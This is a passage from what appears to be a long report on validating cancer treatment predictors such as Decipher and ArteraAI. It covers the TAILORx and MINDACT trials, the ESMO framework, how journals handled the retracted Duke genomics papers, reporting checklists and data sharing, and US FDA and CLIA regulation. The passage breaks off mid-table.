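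That grade comes from a scale that Simon, Paik and Hayes proposed in 2009, on which a stored-sample study reaches level 1B only if at least one other such study gives consistent results. Earlier analyses of Decipher give weaker support for a treatment-predictive claim than for a prognostic one. In RTOG 9601, a trial for men whose cancer had returned after surgery, hormone therapy raised 12-year survival by 2.4 percentage points in men with lower scores and 8.9 in those with higher scores. But Feng acknowledged in *Validation of a 22-gene genomic classifier in patients with recurrent prostate cancer* that the planned analysis did not have the power to detect an interaction. In SAKK 09/10, a trial of two radiation doses after surgery, the score was prognostic but did not identify who benefited from the higher dose. A score can therefore be predictive for one treatment and only prognostic for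 another, so developers have to prove each claim separately.

*Immunological and inflammatory biomarkers of localized and locally advanced prostate cancer* (2026) still classes Decipher and similar tests as primarily prognostic. The prognostic evidence also has gaps. *From inherited susceptibility to tumor state* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies of such tests, 37 of them retrospective, which found only modest improvements over standard risk groups and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. In a combined analysis of three older trials, only 265 of 385 samples with a Decipher score passed quality control. In RTOG 0126, a trial of about 1,500 men, 215 samples passed, far short of the "large majority" that a stored-sample study should have. The figures to look for in RTOG 0815 are therefore the share of men with usable samples, the number of metastases in each score group,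 and the interaction ratio with its interval.

### TAILORx and MINDACT

Two large prospective trials in early breast cancer tested whether women whom a gene-activity score placed at low enough risk could safely go without chemotherapy. Neither trial was designed mainly to prove a treatment interaction.

In TAILORx, researchers used the 21-gene score to decide which women entered the randomised comparison. Women with scores of 10 or below had endocrine therapy alone, and women with scores of 26 or above also had chemotherapy. The researchers randomly assigned 6,711 women with scores from 11 to 25 to endocrine therapy with or without chemotherapy. Sparano and colleagues (2018) reported that after nine years, 83.3% of those on endocrine therapy alone and 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy were alive without invasive cancer. The hazard ratio was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94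 to 1.24. The researchers had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 1.32 would count as not meaningfully worse, and the whole interval lay below that limit.

Among women aged 50 or younger, however, chemotherapy prevented about 6.5 distant recurrences per 100 women with scores from 21 to 25, and about 1.6 per 100 with scores from 16 to 20. The benefit depended on the combination of age and score (p = 0.004). Chemotherapy often shuts down the ovaries of younger women, so part of this benefit may be hormonal, and drugs that suppress the ovaries might have the same effect.

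TAILORx provides strong evidence that most women with middle scores can leave out chemotherapy. The trial assigned all women with high scores to chemotherapy, so it provides no randomised evidence that they benefit more from it. That claim is still based largely on the older NSABP B-20 trial, whose data were also used to train the score.

MINDACT used a different score, the 70-gene signature sold as MammaPrint. Researchers classified each of 6,693 women as low or high risk twice, once by clinical features such as tumour size and grade, and once by the signature. Women rated low risk by both methods had no chemotherapy, and those rated high risk by both had it. Only women whose two results disagreed were randomised, to follow either the clinical result or the signature. This avoids the main weakness of a strategy trial, because every randomised woman would have received different advice in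 the other arm.

The key group was 1,550 women with high clinical risk but a low-risk signature. The researchers required that, among those who did not receive chemotherapy, the confidence interval for five-year survival without distant metastasis have a lower limit of at least 92%. Survival was 94.7%, with a lower limit of 92.5%. This tested only prognosis, though, and women who received chemotherapy did 1.5 percentage points better. At eight years the difference was 2.6 points overall, about five points in women aged 50 or younger and almost zero in older women, the same pattern as in TAILORx.

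Both trials show that a predictor can justify withholding a drug without proof of an interaction if the group's risk is low enough. This reasoning does not apply to the ArteraAI prostate test, whose negative group had a 7.4% risk of metastasis with radiotherapy alone. A drug that cut this risk by a third would prevent about 25 metastases per 1,000 men, so the case for withholding the drug depends on it working less well in these men.

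### What ESMO's framework asks for

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its framework for AI-based predictors online in November 2025. Aldea and colleagues sort the tools by how far they depart from established tests, and ask for more evidence as the distance grows:

| Class | What the software does | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measures an established marker from the data a human would use | Counting cells that stain for PD-L1 | Agreement with at least two experts working blind |
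| B | Estimates an established marker from other data | Predicting a gene mutation from an ordinary slide | Comparison with the standard test, on good retrospective data |
| C1 | Estimates prognosis from new patterns | Predicting recurrence from a slide | Good retrospective data from trials or routine care, and comparison with prognostic markers in use |
| C2 | Predicts the effect of a treatment from new patterns | The ArteraAI prostate test | At least two treatment groups, or comparison with a validated predictive marker; for a new treatment, a prospective trial |

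Class B tools usually select patients for a definitive test. EAGLE, for example, estimates from a slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene. It reduced the need for rapid EGFR tests, but all patients still had full gene sequencing, so a wrong estimate did little harm. If a company wants its software to replace the molecular test, the panel also asks for retrospective evidence on patients' outcomes, at least for the next year or two. Even if the software's error rates were as low as those of standard assays, 28.6% of the experts would want a confirmatory test before treatment.

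The panel reached these positions by a modified Delphi process, which collects expert opinion through repeated anonymous votes. The 37 experts held four rounds. The first was exploratory, the experts voted on specific statements in the next two, and the last followed peer review. Agreement of 50% to 75% counted as "majority approval", at least 75% as consensus, and at least 96% as strong consensus. The experts also rated statements on a seven-point scale, with limits on the average score and the spread of ratings.

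The panel reached a majority but no consensus on two questions. One was whether class B tools need a silent trial like the one in I³LUNG. The panel holds that developers may be advised, but not strictly obliged, to run one.

The other question was whether a class C2 tool for a standard treatment needs prospective validation. The argument against requiring it is that doctors already know the effects of standard treatments well, and that careful retrospective studies can test the interaction. For markers of resistance, most of the panel accepted such studies, including studies of routine care. The routine-care studies would have to adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients, for example by giving more weight to the types of patient that one group has too few of. These methods can balance only recorded characteristics, and a doctor's impression that a patient looks frail often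 influences treatment without being recorded.

This disagreement applies to the ArteraAI prostate test, because hormone therapy is a standard treatment and the validation was retrospective. Aldea and colleagues cite the test as their first example of a C2 tool and note that it was the first AI-based predictive marker in the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. But the FDA authorised it only for estimating prognosis.

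The weakest part of the framework is the option to compare a C2 tool with a validated predictive marker instead of comparing two treatment groups. Two scores can agree on most patients because both track how aggressive the tumour is. Treatment would change for the patients on whom the scores disagree, and only a comparison of treated and untreated patients can show which score is right about them.

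### Waiting for proof or acting on the evidence

Supporters of early use point out that waiting also harms patients. *Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies* notes that a fully prospective study can take many years, by which time the marker may be obsolete. In RTOG 9408, about 120 metastases occurred among 1,594 men in about 15 years. At that rate, detecting an interaction ratio of 0.50 would take almost 3,900 men followed for equally long, if a third of them were marker-positive. The result would arrive around 2045 at the earliest, and until then doctors would keep giving hormone therapy to many men who gain little from it.

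The opposite view is that a wrong predictor harms patients without anyone noticing. *Randomized Phase II Cancer Clinical Trials to Validate Predictive Biomarkers* argues that doctors cannot use a marker to select treatment until researchers have validated it, because relying on a wrong marker is very risky. If a man forgoes hormone therapy after a negative test and then develops metastases, neither he nor his doctor will know whether the therapy would have prevented them.

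Based on figures from RTOG 9408, if the predictor is right, withholding hormone therapy from 1,000 predictor-negative men leads to roughly five extra metastases in 15 years and spares all 1,000 the side effects. If the predictor is worthless, these men benefit as much as everyone else in the trial, where hormone therapy reduced metastases from 9.8% to 5.9%, so withholding it leads to about 39 extra metastases. If there is a 20% chance that the predictor is worthless, the expected number is about 12.

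Whether 12 metastases are too many depends on how much a man minds four months of side effects. A man who dreads hormone therapy could reasonably act on a negative result today, but one who would accept it for a benefit of one or two percentage points should not decline it because of this test. For a drug that cures a large share of patients, even a small chance that the score is worthless would outweigh the side effects avoided.

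There are also options between acting now and waiting 20 years. Applying the locked ArteraAI software to stored slides from RTOG 0815 would take months and would test the interaction in a second randomised trial, with modern radiation doses. This should be done before negative results routinely change treatment. Once doctors and patients trust the test, few men with a negative result will agree to have hormone therapy assigned at random, and a mistaken classification will be much harder to discover.

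## What journals can enforce

Doctors often first read about a predictor in a journal, and the people who plan trials cite journal articles as evidence that it works. Editors can require authors to show their data and methods before publication, and can correct or retract an article afterwards. In the Duke case, journals retracted the main papers about three to four years after the first complaints.

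### How journals handled the Duke papers

A statistician could have spotted one warning sign in the 2006 *Nature Medicine* paper without seeing any data. The paper gave p-values for simple linear regressions but attributed them to a log-rank test, which compares survival times. The Institute of Medicine did not know whether a statistician had reviewed the paper, at Duke or for the journal, but judged any such review inadequate.

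Baggerly and Coombes first wrote to the Duke group in November 2006 and contacted the journals seven months later. The table combines dates from the Institute's chronology and Baggerly's slides. Its last row covers letters from other readers.

| Journal and paper | First letter | What the journal did | Retraction | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature Medicine*, drug signatures | June 2007 | Printed it with a reply in November 2007; refused a second letter in June 2008 | January 2011 | 3 years 7 months |
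| *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, cisplatin and pemetrexed | November 2007 | Refused it twice, without explanation | November 2010 | 3 years |
| *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, ovarian cancer | November 2007 | Printed it with a reply in March 2008 | January 2012 | 4 years 2 months |
| *Lancet Oncology*, European breast cancer trial | May 2008 | Refused it in June 2008; warned readers in July 2010 | February 2011 | 2 years 9 months |
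| *New England Journal of Medicine*, lung cancer prognosis | Printed January 2007 | Printed a reply and a correction | March 2011 | At least 4 years 2 months |

The journals' decisions reinforced one another. In their *Nature Medicine* reply, Potti and Nevins argued that the method had worked again in two other studies, one in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* and one about to appear in *Lancet Oncology*. When Baggerly and Coombes challenged the *Lancet Oncology* study, the journal rejected their letter. In the rejection, it mentioned "the withering criticism of your work by Potti et al" (the *Nature Medicine* reply) and described the dispute as "a statistical debate with no right or wrong answer". But whether a cell line is sensitive or resistant to a drug has a right answer, and three months later the journal published an erratum correcting those labels.

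Printing a letter did not help much either. According to the Institute of Medicine, the original authors normally reply last, and some journals have no provision for further correspondence. Editors are reluctant to print a letter without a reply, so authors can delay its publication by not answering. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, did not link letters to the articles they criticised, so a doctor who looked up the Duke paper there could miss the criticism.

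Corrected versions could also contain errors. The list of leukaemia samples that Duke posted in August 2008 still had contradictory labels. In February 2009 Baggerly and Coombes told two journals that the Duke group had reused a heatmap, a coloured chart of gene activity. One of the journals, *Clinical Cancer Research*, posted a correction in April that Baggerly described as incorrect.

These decisions mattered outside the journals. In June 2008 *Nature Medicine* refused the second letter and referred the critics back to Nevins and Potti. The following month the Moffitt Cancer Center opened its trial based on the paper. By October 2011 the five papers in the table had 922 citations in total.

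The retractions began only after outside pressure on Duke. The Cancer Letter's *Nevins Retracts Key Paper By Duke Group* (2010) reported that the first retraction was based on data Duke had received the previous November and had apparently disregarded. In March 2010, a year before the *New England Journal of Medicine* paper on a lung cancer score was retracted, the NCI concluded that the score should no longer play a part in one of its trials.

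Baggerly had met similar resistance before. In 2002 *The Lancet* published a paper on a blood test for ovarian cancer, later known as OvaCheck. The journal rejected his team's letter about the data as "too technical for our readership".

### Checklists, deposit rules and reruns

The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2012 that journals require researchers who publish clinical studies of such tests to register their trials and supply the relevant parts of the research protocol. It also called for them to place the data, analysis plan, code and complete computing steps in an independently managed database. Its announcement, reposted in Research Advocacy Network's *IOM Report* (2012), specified that authors should disclose data and code when they submit a paper. Reviewers can then use the files while the editor can still refuse the paper. Authors who fear that competitors will use their data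 first could give reviewers confidential access until publication.

Baggerly and Coombes proposed a similar list in 2011, but added two things that a database of finished files would lack. They wanted evidence of where the raw data came from, so that others could check the labels, and a written description of every step done by hand.

Journals can also ask for a completed checklist, and three are relevant to cancer predictors. REMARK (McShane, Altman and others, 2005) has 20 items for studies of prognostic tumour markers. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses ordinary regression or machine learning. Both cover what authors should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging the quality of a study, 16 on building the model and 18 on testing it.

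| Subject | REMARK | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Where patients came from, their treatments, how the laboratory stored samples | Sources and dates, separately for development and test data | Were the sources suitable and the patients representative? |
| Labels | Definitions of outcomes; whether laboratory staff knew them | Definition of the outcome, who assessed it, any blinding, data quality checks | Did assessors judge outcomes in the same way for everyone, without knowing the predictors? |
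| Locking | How the authors chose any cutoff | Full model, cutoffs and later changes; where to find the protocol, or a statement that none exists | No direct question; the nearest concerns leakage |
| Validation | Any further checks, such as internal validation | Differences between development and test patients; performance with confidence intervals | Did the team avoid leakage and, when resampling, repeat every building step? |

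The leakage questions in PROBAST+AI cover the gene-selection mistake in Simon's simulation. None of the three checklists requires proof that the developers locked the predictor before they saw the outcomes. None specifically requires a check that each sample came from the named patient, although authors could report one under TRIPOD+AI's item on data quality.

Journals' data-sharing rules vary in strength. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine noted that *Nature* and *Science* made sharing a condition of publication, while *Annals of Internal Medicine* required only a statement of whether the authors were willing to share. The institute advised journals to reject papers on complex biomarkers unless someone independent had certified that the data and software were available.

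A few journals run authors' code. At *Biostatistics*, authors could request a reproducibility review and receive a D for providing data, a C for code, or an R if the journal obtained the same results. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* (Hamilton, Page and colleagues, 2022) reports that *Nature Cancer* reviews code essential to a paper and uses it to reproduce the findings.

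### How much authors report and share

Reviews that score papers against TRIPOD+AI find large gaps in reporting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of 28 studies in cancer care, found that they reported 60% of the items on average, ranging from 48% to 73%. All 28 defined their outcome, but few reported whether the people assessing it were blind to other information. The items that would expose a labelling problem were therefore among the worst reported.

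*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) gives lower figures outside cancer. The machine-learning studies met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items, and the studies with conventional models met 38% of the older TRIPOD items. The difference in checklists may explain part of the gap, because TRIPOD+AI probably did not exist when many of the machine-learning studies were published.

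Adherence scores from different reviews are hard to compare because reviewers decide for themselves what counts as reporting an item. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system.

Few cancer researchers share usable data. Hamilton and colleagues examined a random sample of 306 articles from 2019 across all kinds of cancer research. In 59 articles (19%) the authors stated that their data were publicly available, but the data were accessible for only 49 (16%). Only one data set met the study's conditions for easy reuse, which included a permanent identifier, a recognised repository, an open file format and a licence. Of the 274 articles with statistical tests, 10 (4%) included a statement that the code was available.

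More recent reviews of prediction software also find that most teams keep their code private:

- *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) found that 65 of 371 studies (17.5%) shared at least part of their code, including those that offered it only on request. The review reports an improvement over time. Its figures imply a rise from 15.8% for 2017 to 2023 to 19% afterwards, which is small enough to be chance.
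- *Deep Learning Model-Based Architectures for Lung Tumor Mutation Profiling* (2025) found public code for 5 of 16 studies, and 3 of 12 had shared their own data.

Rules make a difference when they are specific and editors enforce them. In the sample of Hamilton and colleagues, 14 of the 29 articles (48%) subject to a rule that all data must be public complied with it, so journals published 15 articles that broke the rule. None of the six articles subject to a rule on code complied, but six are too few to estimate a rate. Where journals required a statement about data availability, 45 of 51 articles (88%) included one. An editor can easily see whether a statement is there, but has to open the files to check the data. Policies that merely encouraged sharing appeared to work no better than having no policy.

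*Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (2025) shows that authors tend to share only what a journal requires. *Radiology* required them to disclose code but not the trained model. Of its 21 deep-learning studies, 14 shared their code and only two shared the model with its weights. Readers can see from the code how a network was trained, but they need the weights to calculate a new patient's score. A deposit rule for predictors therefore has to name the weights, cutoffs and stored reference values as well as the code. Regression models are easier to share because authors can print the formula in the article. Across the journals in the study, 73% of regression models were available, compared with 11.5% of deep-learning models.

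Shared data and code may still not let others repeat an analysis. Baggerly's slides cite a 2009 study in which Ioannidis and colleagues tried to repeat the analyses in 18 microarray papers. They succeeded with two, and for ten the task was impossible even in principle. The Institute of Medicine describes an economics journal that began requiring authors to archive data and code in 1996. Over the next eight years it published 193 articles covered by the rule. Authors deposited something for 69 of them, and outsiders could replicate 14. That is 7% of all the articles and 20% of those with a deposit, so missing deposits explain only part of the failure. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026) describes a planned guideline meant to standardise what authors provide alongside prediction models.

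Neither project studied today's cancer predictors, and modern software makes it easier to package an analysis. But both show why a journal should test a deposit before accepting the paper, while the authors still have a reason to fix the deposit.

### Checking that the authors' account is true

Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. Authors can satisfy several of its items by admitting that something is missing. Those with no protocol or registration comply by saying so, and those who refuse to share their data comply by explaining that the data are unavailable. These admissions are useful because readers can then discount the result. But the checklist cannot reveal a false statement or an honest mistake. The Duke group could have named its data source, defined response correctly and still used the altered patient responses in the doxorubicin manuscript.

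Rerunning the code would not have exposed those changes either, because the group's program would have reproduced the false result from the altered file. A rerun would have helped reveal the shifted gene lists and the four cisplatin genes that the software could not have selected. Someone has to compare the file with the hospital's records to find altered outcomes.

Reviewers object that they have no time for such work. In *Gene Signatures for Cancer Therapy*, a 2010 interview, Master said that no reviewer could trace data as carefully as Baggerly and Coombes, who spent more than 1,500 hours on it. Most of that time went into reconstructing steps that the Duke group could have documented. AI systems that write and run code could also take over much of the rerunning, but like a human reviewer, they would reproduce a false result from an altered file.

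An auditor with access to the hospital records could check 15 random records against them in about five hours. This check would very probably have exposed the altered doxorubicin responses.

Journals have a precedent for asking an outsider to do the audit. According to the Institute of Medicine, a leading medical style manual had a policy against publishing industry-sponsored studies analysed only by the sponsor's own statisticians. An academic or government statistician with all the raw data had to repeat the analysis. For a predictor, the outside auditor would also check a sample of labels against their source. The journal should choose the auditor and decide what the auditor sees, because Duke's outside reviewers in 2009 approved the signatures without seeing Baggerly's report on the ovarian tumours. The authors or their sponsor could pay through the journal.

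Patient privacy limits what authors can publish, but it is a weak reason to withhold the data from everyone. A controlled-access database lets researchers apply for the data and agree to conditions on their use. Hamilton and colleagues counted such data as accessible if the authors stated the conditions. An offer to supply data "on request" is weaker, because the authors decide who gets them and may stop answering, as Potti did in February 2008. If a hospital cannot release records at all, the auditor can check them on site and report only the number of mismatches. To protect commercial secrets, the Institute of Medicine suggested depositing the material with a third party that would keep it confidential.

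These checks cost too much to apply to every early study, and most published predictors are never used in patient care. Journals could reserve the checks for articles that claim a predictor is ready to guide treatment. Such an article would need an outside audit and dated proof, held by a third party, that the developers locked the predictor before they received the validation outcomes. Without that proof, the journal could still publish the work if the abstract called it exploratory and the article gave no treatment advice.

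Authors might send their papers to less demanding journals, so the rule would work best if the main cancer journals adopted it together. Leading medical journals jointly adopted a similar rule for trial registration. The Institute of Medicine noted that registration had increased, but some teams still registered late or left out essential information, and many journals still published unregistered trials. Editors would therefore need to check compliance with a shared rule.

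Even a strict journal cannot stop a trial. Duke's first lung cancer trial began four months before the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* published the cisplatin signature that guided it. Duke ended the trials before the first retraction appeared.

Editors can warn the people who have the power to stop a trial. The Institute of Medicine advised journals to alert the authors' institution and every co-author when someone raises a serious question about a paper's accuracy. Co-authors may know things that the lead researchers leave out. In October 2009 the *Lancet Oncology* paper's European co-authors told The Cancer Letter that its validation had never been blind, contradicting Nevins. Their chief bioinformatician had asked Duke in 2008 to explain the predictions, without success.

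An editor who receives a serious complaint should also search trial registries for studies that rely on the paper. Baggerly and Coombes did not learn of the Duke trials until June 2009, although ClinicalTrials.gov had listed the first one since July 2007, a month after their letter reached *Nature Medicine*.

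## What regulators require in the United States and Europe

Regulators, unlike journals, can stop a company from selling a test or a hospital from using it to choose treatment. Their requirements depend on who makes the predictor, where it runs and what its maker claims for it, so two predictors that lead to the same advice may face very different checks.

### Two routes in the United States

A company that sells a test kit, or software that hospitals run themselves, generally needs the FDA's permission, because the law treats both as medical devices. A laboratory that designs a test and runs it on samples that doctors send in can offer it as a laboratory-developed test. The federal agency that runs Medicare regulates these laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA).

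| Route | Used for | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| FDA premarket approval | Class III devices, the strictest category | Its own evidence that the device is safe and effective |
| FDA De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Evidence that the FDA can control the risks without premarket approval |
| FDA 510(k) | Usually a class II device that resembles one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device, the "predicate" |
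| CLIA | Laboratory-developed tests | That the laboratory is competent and its measurements are reliable |

Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for a specific type of device. A kind of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically, whatever its risk, and stays there until the FDA reclassifies it.

Under CLIA, a laboratory must establish the accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity of its own test, a process called analytical validation, before it reports patients' results. Inspectors come about every two years and examine a sample of the tests, usually after patients have received results. For the 21-gene score, they could check whether the laboratory measures RNA repeatably, but they would not check whether women with high scores relapse more often, because CLIA does not cover clinical validation.

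CLIA offers some protection against mix-ups by requiring a laboratory to be able to identify each patient's specimen from its arrival to the final report. The requirement does not cover the research samples used to derive a signature, so a laboratory could comply fully while running one built on reversed labels.

New York State goes further, requiring laboratories anywhere in the country to get its permission before testing samples from New York. For higher-risk tests, state reviewers first examine both clinical and analytical validation.

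Before granting a premarket approval, the FDA routinely sends inspectors to study sites to compare the submitted data with patients' records, but it seldom does this for a 510(k). Such a comparison would have exposed the altered responses in the Duke manuscript.

A test's regulatory route is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. The FDA cleared MammaPrint, the 70-gene signature, as a prognostic test in 2007. Oncotype DX reached the market as a laboratory-developed test, but the TAILORx trial later provided randomised evidence for it that few FDA-cleared predictors can match.

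Some software needs neither route, because US law has since 2016 excluded certain advice software from the definition of a device, provided that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation. A formula that combines nine facts from the health record, like the conventional model in I³LUNG, might qualify for this exclusion, but software that analyses scans or pathology slides cannot.

### The laboratory-test rule of 2024

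The FDA long maintained that laboratory-developed tests were medical devices, but it chose not to enforce its rules on most of them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy in stages over four years. It argued that a laboratory's own test can have the same parts and purpose as a company's kit, and does the same harm when it is wrong. It also pointed out that since 1976 the tests had changed from simple ones that hospitals made for their own patients to complex ones that large companies ran on samples from the whole country.

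The rule would have affected existing predictors less than its critics and supporters often implied. The FDA did not intend to require premarket review of tests already on sale unless laboratories changed them significantly, nor of tests that New York State had approved.

Laboratory organisations sued, arguing that a laboratory test is a professional service rather than a product, and that Congress had created CLIA to govern it. They also warned that the cost of FDA review would force laboratories to drop tests, especially for rare conditions, and slow improvements to the others.

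On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas sided with the laboratories and vacated the rule. It held that the FDA's authority over devices covers physical products but not laboratory services. The court did not rule on whether the tests are accurate. The FDA formally rescinded the rule on 19 September 2025. It still regulates the kits, instruments and software that companies sell to hospitals.

The laboratories have good but limited evidence of quality. In a September 2026 letter responding to the Medicare administrator's request for views on the CLIA rules, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) cited a decade or more of excellent results in proficiency testing, in which laboratories analyse the same samples and compare answers. Two of its references concern tests for cancer mutations. Many laboratories look for the same mutations, so they can compare results. If only one company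 runs a secret formula, it has no other laboratories to compare with, and even if it did, proficiency testing would not show that the formula predicts relapse.

The association also wrote that only "clinically and analytically valid laboratory tests" should be used in practice, so it disagrees with the FDA about who should judge clinical validity. Outside New York, the laboratory itself usually makes that judgement at present, until a payer is asked to cover the test.

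Some hospitals build predictors for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks such models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

### When a trial needs an exemption

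A wrong score can harm patients in a trial before the test goes on sale. Researchers may therefore need an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to use an unauthorised device in a study.

This requirement does not apply to diagnostic tests if taking the sample adds no serious risk and doctors confirm the result by an established method. A predictor used to choose treatment usually fails the second condition, because there is no established method for answering the same question. The sponsor must then judge whether the study poses a "significant risk", and the hospital's ethics board reviews that judgement. If the risk is significant, the FDA has to approve an exemption before the first patient enrols. Otherwise the sponsor needs only the ethics board's approval, but must still meet basic duties such as informed consent and monitoring. The FDA can overrule both the sponsor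 and the board.

Whether the risk is significant depends mainly on what would happen to a patient with a wrong result. It is significant if that patient could miss an effective treatment or receive a more dangerous one than in usual care. An extra biopsy from a hazardous site can also make the risk significant.

| What the trial does with the score | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Hides it from doctors and patients | No exemption application, if the study uses tissue already taken |
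| Uses it only to divide patients into groups before randomising them | Often not a significant risk, because chance decides the treatment |
| Uses it to withhold chemotherapy that might prevent a relapse | Significant risk |
| Uses it to choose between two standard drugs | Depends on how much a wrong choice could cost the patient |

The Duke trials belong in the last row of the table. Two of them enrolled people whose cancer was still curable. The group opened the trials without an investigational device exemption from the FDA. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine asked the FDA to explain its requirements for such tests more clearly. Sponsors of cancer drug trials can now ask the FDA to judge the test's risk as part of its review of the drug study.

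The 2025 ruling made it less clear whether a laboratory needs a device exemption to use a test in a trial when it designs and runs the test itself, since such a test may be a service and not a device. A sponsor can still ask the FDA, but a researcher who believes that no exemption is necessary may never ask. Only the ethics board and the funder would then check the predictor.

### One prostate test, two sets of claims

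Artera's prostate cancer test shows how the routes differ. The FDA (2025) granted the company's De Novo request on 31 July 2025, 248 days after receiving it. The software estimates a man's ten-year risks of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. It is for men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread and who are candidates for curative treatment or active surveillance (regular checks instead of immediate treatment).

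Artera also offers the test through its own laboratory, where the report covers hormone therapy as well. The claim that some men "will likely not benefit" from the drugs therefore reaches patients through a route that does not include a review of clinical validation. This is lawful, and the claim is based on a randomised trial, RTOG 9408, but the FDA's authorisation does not cover it.

The order created a new category of device, software that analyses digital images for cancer prognosis. Its special controls will apply to every later product of this type:

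- The maker must describe the data used to train, tune and test the software. The training data must reflect the conditions of real use, including several sites, varied patients and difficult cases.
- Repeated measurements must show that the results are reproducible, and the maker must report where the images came from and who produced them.
- The clinical validation data must be independent of the development data and representative of the intended patients, with separate results for relevant groups.
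- The labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail, and any limitations of the development data.

These requirements include independent data, which CLIA does not demand. However, they do not include a check that each slide belongs to the named patient, proof that the developers fixed the software before they saw the outcomes, or a comparison with what doctors can already predict from the usual clinical facts. Aldea and colleagues ask for that comparison in prognostic tools.

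The clearance of ArteraAI Breast in May 2026 shows how the FDA applied the controls. The company used its prostate software as the predicate, although the new product reads a different cancer, uses surgical specimens instead of biopsies and sorts patients into two risk groups rather than three. The validation cohort consisted of patients diagnosed at three US sites between 2006 and 2019, all of whom had received endocrine therapy. At five years the results were:

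| Risk group | Patients | Distant metastases | Five-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 827 | 7 | 0.9% (0.4% to 1.8%) |
| High | 444 | 38 | 8.7% (6.4% to 11.8%) |
| Everyone | 1,271 | 45 | 3.6% (2.7% to 4.8%) |

The FDA noted that the risk in each group differed significantly from the risk in the whole cohort, and judged the differences clinically important. This is a modest standard, because the software receives the tumour's size and the state of the lymph nodes, which doctors already use to judge risk. A score calculated without the image might also meet it.

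The most useful figure for a woman considering whether to skip chemotherapy is the ten-year risk of distant metastasis among the 622 low-risk patients who had endocrine therapy alone. Ten of them developed distant metastases, an estimated risk of 2.8% (interval 1.5% to 5.4%). Doctors had chosen this treatment for all 622, so the result may not hold for low-risk women whose doctors would have recommended chemotherapy.

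The development data were less representative than the special controls might lead one to expect. Six trials supplied slides from 16,553 patients, although the developers did not use all of them. The European trials had not recorded race, so it was missing for about half of the patients, and only 432 were recorded as Black. In the largest trial, every slide came from a biopsy, although the product reads surgical specimens. The independent validation partly addresses both concerns because it used surgical specimens and 11% of its patients were African American, although few of them developed metastases.

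The FDA also cleared TumorSight Risk in 2026. This software from SimBioSys uses breast MRI scans, so it needs no tumour tissue.

Artera would need to submit a new application for the FDA to authorise the hormone therapy claim. The new category covers only prognostic estimates, so adding the claim would be a major change in intended use. The agency's recent review of gene tests shows that it has accepted similar evidence for another product.

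### Companion diagnostics move to the lighter route

Companion diagnostics have usually needed premarket approval. In January 2024 the FDA announced that it would move most of its high-risk diagnostics to class II. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran its device centre, expected that special controls would also be enough for most future companion diagnostics, as RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported. The plan survived both the change of administration and the defeat of the laboratory-test rule. It has three parts for cancer:

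| Type of test | What it detects | Proposed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ hybridisation | Extra, missing or rearranged genes, seen under a microscope | 11 June 2025 | Final; published 17 August 2026, effective 16 September |
| Gene tests | Mutations and other DNA or RNA markers | 25 November 2025 | No final order by mid-November 2026 |
| Tissue staining | Proteins such as PD-L1 and HER2 | 12 November 2026 | Open for comment until 11 January 2027 |

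FDA's hybridisation order, *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026), covers tests for HER2, for rearrangements of the ALK gene and for a missing piece of chromosome 17. Tests that are already approved can stay on sale without a new application, but new tests and significant changes to existing ones need a 510(k). A maker can use an existing test as the predicate for one with a new cutoff or a new drug if the maker's data show that the intended use is the same and that technical differences raise no new safety questions.

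The FDA had apparently not finalised its order on the gene tests by mid-November 2026. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA is Really Doing It* (2026), a blog post written by ChatGPT, found no final order on the FDA's list in early September. In mid-November, Gayed's *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (2026) still treated the hybridisation order as the latest in the series. That order took 432 days from proposal to publication. At the same pace, the order for the gene tests would follow at the end of January 2027 and the one for the staining tests in January 2028, two months after the FDA's target for finishing the programme.

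The details of the staining proposal also come from Gayed's investor newsletter. He reports that a premarket approval application costs $636,732 in fees, compared with $28,653 for a 510(k), and that the FDA's target for a decision falls from 180 days of review to 90. Ventana, Roche's tissue diagnostics business, had petitioned the FDA to move PD-L1 tests to class II. Gayed found it odd that one of the two dominant makers wanted to lower a barrier to competitors. He thinks the old system was expensive for the makers too, because they had to file about 270 supplements to 22 original approvals.

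The FDA bases its case on long experience with the technology and a good safety record. For gene tests, it found 147 reports of problems, most without harm to the patient, and no recalls in the most serious category. For staining tests, Gayed counts 48 reports since 1998. These figures suggest that broken kits and contaminated reagents are rare, but they are weak evidence about wrong results, which patients and doctors seldom discover.

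How much protection remains depends on the special controls. The table compares those for hybridisation and gene tests with those for prognostic software:

| Evidence | Prognostic image software | Hybridisation tests | Gene tests (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
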